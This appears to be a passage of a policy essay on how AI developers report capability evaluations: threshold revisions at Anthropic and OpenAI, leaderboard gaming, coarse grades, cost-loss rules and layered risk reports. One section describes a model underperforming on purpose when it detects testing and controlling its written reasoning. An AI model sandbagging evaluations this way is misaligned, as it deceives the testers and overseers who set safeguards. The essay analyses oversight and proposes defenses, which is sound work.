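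Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, accused Anthropic in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He pointed out that its security standard no longer covered theft by any employee with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the revision minor. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether the standard required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time the company had.

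The dates show that Anthropic had the opportunity to lower a requirement just before it had to meet it. Greenblatt infers Anthropic's purpose from the timing, but the company may instead have found an ambiguity in its rules because it was about to apply them. Karnofsky's account is stronger evidence for the critics, because it implies that Anthropic would have failed the standard on the stricter reading.

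In 2023 Anthropic committed to define its ASL-4 standard by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Opus 4 without doing so. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment, and that its current policy did define ASL-4 capability thresholds. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also included detailed "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but not in the summary on its website.

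The clearest case of a developer moving a threshold while a model was close to it came in February 2026. Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the next threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is how Anthropic used to define the level above AI R&D-4. Under the old rules, if a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, but it no longer commits to doing so.

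Readers had noticed that the new threshold could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. That is probably harder to reach, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

On the day of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that it had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. It could have kept the old structure and defined those safeguards so loosely that compliance was easy, but it thought this would undermine the intent of the policy. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it wasn't simply a reaction to Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, although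 its verdict on the threshold didn't require one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was less charitable, writing that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient."

Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, were critical at first but became more positive. They would rather a company admit what it won't do than leave in place a promise it would break. That is reasonable, but it mainly concerns Anthropic's earlier promise to pause, which the company could have dropped without also raising the threshold.

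OpenAI has changed its rules as well. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warned that OpenAI's own list of changes was incomplete. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, it announced that it was rewriting the framework again (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The company described its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening. Outsiders could test whether the rewrite tightens the rules by working out how the old and new versions would each rate Astra.

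Both companies have also made decisions that are hard to explain as gaming. Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter protections, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, when each could have used uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. Axios reported that a significant number of OpenAI's Astra and cyber-related research workloads were still paused eleven days after the first announcement. A "Critical" label also advertises a powerful model, so developers have some incentive to give a higher rating. To show intent, critics would need something like a message proposing a new threshold because of a particular model's results. The critics quoted here cite the timing and effects of the changes, which are evidence only of opportunity.

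### When the model holds back

A model could also underperform on purpose, even if its developer is honest. This might happen if the model can tell it is being tested and its training has led it to avoid results that bring restrictions. A cut-off makes this easier, because a model near the cut-off would need to fail only a few extra tasks. But underperforming would make the score wrong on any scale, and repeating the test wouldn't help if the model held back every time.

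Testers therefore need evidence besides the score. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that access to a model's written reasoning can help testers distinguish apparent underperformance from a real limit. This protection is only partial, since some models can control what they write in their reasoning.

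### Gaming a score that has no cut-off

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a continuous score for each model. If models A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. No threshold separates good models from bad ones, but companies like to be near the top.

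*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions of their own on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even with identical or nearly identical versions.

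If the versions are identical, the whole gain comes from luck, as with the lowest of five hacking runs. If they differ, some of the gain is deserved, because a company that releases the best of its ten versions should get a better score. But the top-scoring version will usually have benefited from luck as well as quality, and voters can't tell how much of its lead came from luck.

In addition to the problem of private testing, the site showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. This gave their developers more data, which they could use to fit their models to voters' tastes and raise their scores without improving the models' general quality.

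Replacing categories with numbers in safety reports would remove the special reward for being just below a line, but developers would still be rewarded for looking safer. Numbers would also make some kinds of gaming easier to catch. If a developer reports 35 out of 100 and an outside team with better prompts gets 55, readers can see that the developer's testing was weak. They would miss this if both had reported only "below the threshold".

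### Why a coarse grade can reveal more

Many organisations that certify products measure them on a fine scale but publish only a "pass". Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, argue that publishing only a pass can leave the public better informed when certification is voluntary, because mediocre firms won't apply if their exact scores will be published.

In their simplest example, product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own quality, and applying for a certificate costs c on the same scale. Buyers assume an uncertified product has the average quality of all uncertified products. Suppose c is 0.4 and the certifier publishes exact scores. A firm with quality x gets x − 0.4 if it applies. If it stays out along with every firm below it, buyers value its product at x/2. The two are equal when x is 0.8, so only the top fifth of firms apply.

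If the certifier instead publishes only whether a product is above 0.5, buyers will assume that certified products average 0.75 and uncertified ones 0.25. The difference of 0.5 is more than the cost, so every seller with a product above 0.5 applies. What Harbaugh and Rasmusen call an "honors" scheme does better still, by giving ordinary passes the same grade and the best products exact scores.

| What the certifier publishes | Firms that apply | Buyers' average squared error |
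|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass above 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4 to 0.8, exact scores above | Top 60% | 0.011 |

The result depends on c, the cost of applying. If c were 0.1, the top 80% of firms would apply under exact scores, and the error would be only 0.0007, far lower than under pass-or-fail. Pass-or-fail beats exact scores in this example only when c is above about 0.31.

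Environmental labels fit the theory. Of 174 voluntary labels from OECD countries, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, for instance, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, but the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, though, and governments may have had other reasons to require detail.

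A developer that would refuse to publish its hacking scores might similarly agree to publish a level. But the argument for coarse grades weakens as governments make safety reporting compulsory, because they can then demand the exact scores. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also assume an independent certifier that measures quality perfectly and wants to inform the public, whereas AI developers mostly grade themselves. A grader with other motives may choose coarse grades for its own benefit. In *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor attribute coarse credit ratings to the rating agencies' pursuit of revenue, although in their model the coarseness can still benefit society.

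Karnofsky expects Anthropic to be more honest in its new risk reports because an unwelcome conclusion no longer forces it to stop work. This is plausible, but the same change made the threshold much weaker. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

### Making gaming harder

Developers can fix their test effort by publishing the tools, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget before they see any results. In its review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. If it had published a test plan, outsiders could have objected before the tests were run. Such a plan should set a minimum level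 of effort, so that testers can still use better methods as they appear.

Publishing every run removes the benefit of choosing among them. In the example of the five runs, it cuts the chance of a result below the line from 84% to 17%, if readers use the average. Using the highest run instead would cause many false alarms. A model with a true rate of 55% would have a 64% chance of reaching 60 at least once in five runs. Outsiders also need to know how many runs there were. Developers could register each run with an independent body before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

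Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a low score, but they need enough time and access to find what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who can inspect a model's internal workings or train it further have a better chance of finding hidden abilities than those who can only send prompts and read the answers. If testers keep access to the same version after its release, they can also repeat the developer's tests and check that the developer didn't report only favorable results. Wider access takes up the developer's staff time and creates a risk of leaks, though Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries could manage both.

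Testers chosen by a developer may still worry about not being invited back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is better than letting the people who want to release the model choose the reviewers.

Rules for changing a threshold are the least developed remedy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. OpenAI has said that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to a statement quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't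 meaningfully increase the overall risk. These rules specify who may change a threshold and on what grounds, but they don't stop a company from changing one that a model is about to cross.

A simple addition would be to rate the next model under both the old and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the ninth version in less than three years and the fifth since February, so readers can lose track of what a verdict means. Karnofsky objects to rigid commitments because they can tie a company to rules that turn out to be bad for safety. Rating a model under both thresholds would still let Anthropic fix a bad rule. After February 2026, it would have required one more verdict, on whether the next model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

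## Which form of report suits which decision?

Rating a model under both the old and the new threshold would let outsiders see whether the rule had become looser. They would still have to decide for themselves what to do about the model, because people who face different consequences should respond differently to the same result.

### The cost–loss rule

Users of weather warnings have a simple rule for such decisions. Suppose that precautions cost C and prevent a loss L, and that the danger is real with probability p. Someone who takes the precautions pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't take them loses L with probability p, or pL on average. The precautions are therefore worth taking if

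p > C/L

A fruit grower who can protect a $100,000 crop from frost for $10,000 should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) describes this cost-to-loss ratio of 0.1 as typical for people who use weather warnings.

The model that solved 62 of 100 hacking tasks has about a 65% chance of having a true success rate above the 60% threshold. Suppose a model above the threshold leads to $100 million of damage at any company that hasn't improved its defences, and a model below it leads to none. (Real damage wouldn't depend so sharply on the threshold, and the 65% is not the chance of an attack.) A bank can improve its defences for $10 million, which is a cost-to-damage ratio of 0.1. A manufacturer with thousands of old machines would have to spend $80 million, which is a ratio of 0.8.

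Each company can expect $65 million of damage if it does nothing, so the bank should spend the money but the manufacturer shouldn't. If the developer publishes only "at or above the threshold", both companies may treat the danger as certain and pay. The manufacturer would then spend $15 million more than its expected damage.

The label can also mislead in the other direction. If the model had solved 57 tasks, the chance that it was above the threshold would be about 26%. Both companies would read "below the threshold" and do nothing, although the bank could have spent $10 million to avoid $26 million of expected damage.

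An assessor who advises only the bank can apply the rule and send a yes or no, and the bank doesn't need to see the 65%. But if the assessor publishes one verdict for everybody, they are in effect choosing a single ratio for all of them.

The rule also shows what the Brier score means for decisions. Suppose readers' ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the true probability is p and the report gives r. Only the readers whose ratios lie between p and r will decide wrongly. Averaged over all readers, their mistakes cost a share of the loss L equal to

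(r − p)² / 2

which is half the Brier penalty for reporting r instead of p. With a loss of $100 million, treating 65% as certainty costs the average reader about $6 million. Treating it as 67.5%, the middle of the US intelligence band for "likely", costs about $30,000. When the possible harm is extreme, however, most readers' ratios are close to zero. If a precaution costs $30 million and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, the ratio is 0.0003, and "below 1%" doesn't settle whether to take it.

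The rule minimises the average loss, which may be the wrong aim when a single loss could be ruinous. Stephenson gives the example of a warning system for freezing days, which occur about once a month. The average loss is lowest if the system gives false alarms on 8% of the safe days, but the loss in an unusually bad month is lowest if it gives them on 23%. By Stephenson's formula, the first setting catches about 47% of the freezing days and the second about 75%. People who couldn't survive a bad month should accept the extra false alarms, as should a society that might not recover from an AI catastrophe.

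The rule also requires estimates of C and L. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider cost–benefit analysis poorly suited to highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can price. The rule is more useful to the bank than to a government estimating the cost of a pandemic.

### Categories as commitments

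When a report gives a probability, people can still argue about what action it requires after they have seen it. A developer that publishes a threshold and the accompanying safeguards has to debate the required action before it knows which model will cross the threshold or how much money a delay would cost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a rule of this kind in May 2025, which let the company release a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold or if the stronger safeguards were already in place. Anthropic later credited the policy with making it build better classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The EU's Code of Practice also makes companies define their risk tiers in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this keeps them from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release.

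Categories also save time, because staff can prepare a response for each one. OpenAI announced tighter controls on Astra the day after it decided it could not rule out Critical capability. Categories also make it easier to hold a company to account. If a developer says a model requires certain safeguards and releases it without them, anyone can see the breach, whereas a figure of "65%" alone would not show that the developer had broken a promise.

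None of this requires a coarse measurement. "We will add safeguards if the probability exceeds 10%" is just as binding as "we will add safeguards if the model is High". Either commitment depends on the developer publishing both the threshold and the consequence of crossing it. Jackson and colleagues write of their own proposal that even a well-quantified threshold is useful only if somebody has to act on it.

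Many published thresholds are too vague to compare a score against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers. Only the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research was precise, and Anthropic had not explained how it would measure that acceleration. Anthropic's July 2026 policy is more detailed. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in the combined effect of more computing and better algorithms, a year that met the threshold would bring roughly an 81-fold gain, as much as two normal years. But Anthropic must also judge whether automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the speed-up, and the policy gives no number for that.

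A commitment also has to last. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. A flexible policy can respond better to new evidence, but it loses much of the value of categories because people can't rely as much on the commitments attached to them.

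### Near the line

Suppose the developer's own safeguards cost $30 million and would prevent $100 million of damage, so they are worth buying if the chance that they are needed is above 30%. The chance that the model's true rate is above 60% is about 41% if it solves 59 tasks and about 49% if it solves 60. The safeguards are worth buying in both cases, but the developer's rule requires them only if the model solves 60.

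This developer should move its trigger to 58 tasks, where the probability of being above the line first exceeds 30%. The right trigger would be 54 for a ratio of 0.1 and 65 for a ratio of 0.8. A developer can work out the trigger before the test and still have a simple yes-or-no rule.

Moving the trigger doesn't help a developer that has to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act. While its models were in the "zone of ambiguity" around a threshold, the company could apply its own safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" when asking others to do the same.

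### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The thresholds described so far concern what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares them with limits on the risk itself. For example, a rule might forbid a model from raising the chance of a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries have similar limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

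A risk threshold is defined by what society cares about, and a company can use the same units for biological and hacking risks. A capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from, and companies and governments each hold only part of the relevant information. A company can also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest making this harder by asking separate assessors about each step of an attack.

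They therefore recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions about a model. Suppose a developer decides that a model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack. Its experts estimate that a model that solves 60% of the hacking tasks would add exactly one point, so the capability threshold is 60%. They also estimate that the added risk doubles with every further ten percentage points of tasks solved.

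This lets people debate the risk estimate when no release depends on it, and the developer can then test each new model against the threshold. But any errors in the experts' estimates carry over. The threshold should have been 40% if all their estimates are four times too low, and 80% if they are four times too high. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

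Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Other industries offer little guidance, since the yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make this decision.

Developers have mostly followed the second half of this advice. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that the industry still usually relies on capability thresholds. Some companies link their thresholds to harm scenarios, but these scenarios mainly show that the harm is possible and often neglect outside factors such as who might attack. Without a stated limit on risk, it is hard to justify setting a threshold at 60% rather than 40%.

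Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. Its decisions therefore depend more on risk assessment than Koessler and colleagues recommended, but it describes the risk in words such as "low" and sets no numerical limit. Koessler and colleagues give "only proceed if risk is deemed low" as an example of a qualitative threshold, and note that regulators very rarely use this kind. Like other risk thresholds, it relies on an unreliable estimate, and it also lacks a limit that outsiders can check.

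Developers should also state in any risk report what they are comparing the model with. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies often measure added risk against a moving baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, every increase looks small, but the risk has more than doubled after eight models.

### An extra warning level in biology

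Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns help with known kinds of weapon, as did the threshold that led to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. A model crosses the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can develop new kinds. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed only the first, but added protections against both dangers.

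The second threshold covers the whole process of designing the agent, checking that it works, preparing it for use and spreading it. Nobody can ethically test the whole process. Assessors need evidence about every part to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but they can justify "not crossed" by pointing to one part it can't handle. Suppose they are 80% sure that the model can handle each part. If their doubts about the four parts are independent, they should be only 41% sure that it can handle them all, so they could honestly report that it probably hasn't crossed the threshold even though it can probably handle each part.

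A proposal from 2026 would keep both thresholds and put warning levels between them. A level might depend on how much faster people complete a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, or on how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would decide in advance which result triggers which protection. Partial evidence would then be a reason to strengthen protections, and anyone who wanted weaker ones would have to explain why. Google DeepMind's alerts serve a similar purpose, and Anthropic writes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible for automated research.

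Smaller steps also make mistakes cheaper. Instead of requiring a developer to spend $30 million at a single score threshold, a rule could require $15 million at each of two. A wrong verdict at either threshold would then waste or withhold half as much money, and the developer would gain half as much by lowering a score by a few points.

The main drawback of adding levels is that more scores fall close to a threshold. In the test with 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60%, 17 possible scores are too close to the threshold to show clearly which side the model is on. A second threshold at 40% would add another 17, so a third of all possible scores would leave some doubt about the level. An early warning can also be a false alarm. If a model removes three obstacles to building a weapon but the fourth is still insurmountable, the danger may not have changed much. And trials with people are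 expensive and may not resemble what a real attacker would do.

The middle level also needs a definite consequence, or it will become a place to put difficult cases. The UK nuclear industry's middle level has one. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. Critics find this standard vague, but it still requires operators to act.

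An extra level seems worthwhile in biology, where assessors can't test the final ability and the next set of safeguards is much more demanding. The case for one is weaker in cybersecurity, where testers can let a model attack an entire simulated network.

### A report in layers

A developer can publish the category, the number and the reasons behind them as separate layers, so it doesn't have to choose one form for all its readers. Here is how such a report might look for the running example, with invented details of the testing.

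| Layer | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Raw results and test effort | The model solved 62 of 100 hacking tasks in a single registered run, with one attempt per task. One team spent two weeks on prompts and tools and did no extra training. An appendix gives the result and computing cost for each task. |
| Number and range | The success rate is 62%, with a 95% range of 52% to 71%. The range covers only the choice of tasks. There is about a 65% chance that the true rate is above 60%. |
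| Category and rule | At or above the threshold. Under the rule we published before the test, a model that solves 60 or more tasks must have the stronger safeguards. |
| Confidence and reasons | Low. No second team has tried to get more out of the model, and the tasks leave out active defenders. |
| What would change the verdict | On 100 new tasks of the same kind, 70 or more successes would make us at least 95% sure that the model is above the line, and 46 or fewer would make us at least 95% sure that it is below. A higher score from a better-equipped team would replace this one. |

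Readers can use the last layer to decide whether to wait. Given the first result, the chance that another 100 tasks will reach either of those scores is only about one in seven. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost–loss rule to the choice of whether to wait, which depends on how much the next forecast will improve and what a delay would cost. For the manufacturer in the earlier example, the new tasks have about a 40% chance of making the defences worth buying, and are worth about $4 million. They are worth less than $200,000 to the bank, because it would almost certainly buy the defences anyway. Neither company could calculate these figures from the category alone.

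Anthropic's reports already have some of these layers. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage and stated its confidence separately. Its first full Risk Report, in February 2026, covers the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, the overall risk and future plans for each threat. Plans are useful, but readers can't tell from them which results would make Anthropic change its mind.

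The August 2026 report shows why the layers should be separate. Recent cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and readers could see that change in the rating itself. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction behind the "low" rating for automated research, since the models had outgrown the best tests, and readers could not have learned that from the word "low" alone.

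According to the same article, Anthropic revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier. When a verdict depends on a safeguard, the last layer should include that fact and what the developer will do if the safeguard turns out not to have worked.

### Who needs which layers

| Reader | Main question | Layers to read first |
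|---|---|---|
| Board | Should we release, delay or spend more on safeguards? | Category and rule, probability, confidence, what would change the verdict |
| Regulator | Is the developer's decision acceptable to everyone else? | All five, before release |
| Outside researcher | Is the verdict right? | Raw results and test effort |
| Public | Does this affect me, and did the company keep its word? | Category and rule, with the number beside it |

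A board can look up its company's costs, but the company may not pay for most of the damage. If safeguards cost $30 million and prevent $100 million of damage, the ratio of cost to prevented damage is 0.3, so a 65% chance of danger justifies them. If the company would pay only $20 million of that damage, its own ratio is 1.5, and it would lose money on the safeguards even if the danger were certain. The board therefore needs the category and its published rule as well as the probability, because the rule can commit the company to counting other people's losses.

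It should also see any disagreement among the staff. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with the internal feedback. The report needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers posing similar risks.

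A regulator represents the people who would suffer the rest of the damage, so it needs the probability and a way to check it. According to the law firm BCLP, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market. If these reports contained the raw results, the regulator could also apply one developer's threshold to another developer's model.

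Researchers need the most detail, because they cannot criticize the analysis behind a verdict if they see only the verdict. METR (2026), for example, had access to unpublished material from Anthropic when it reviewed the part of the company's February report that called the risk from automated research "very low". It concluded that the report did not adequately support this verdict, partly because of weaknesses in the analysis.

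Developers have good reasons to withhold some of the raw material, such as working attacks. Anthropic's policy is to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and to disclose where it has cut the public version. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the cuts would keep a safety researcher from assessing the conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time.

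Members of the public will mostly read one sentence, and few will follow a link to a definition, so that sentence should contain the category, the number and the doubt: "We have added stronger safeguards because this model solved 62 of 100 hacking tasks and our rule requires them at 60, but the score is too close to 60 for us to be sure the model needs them."
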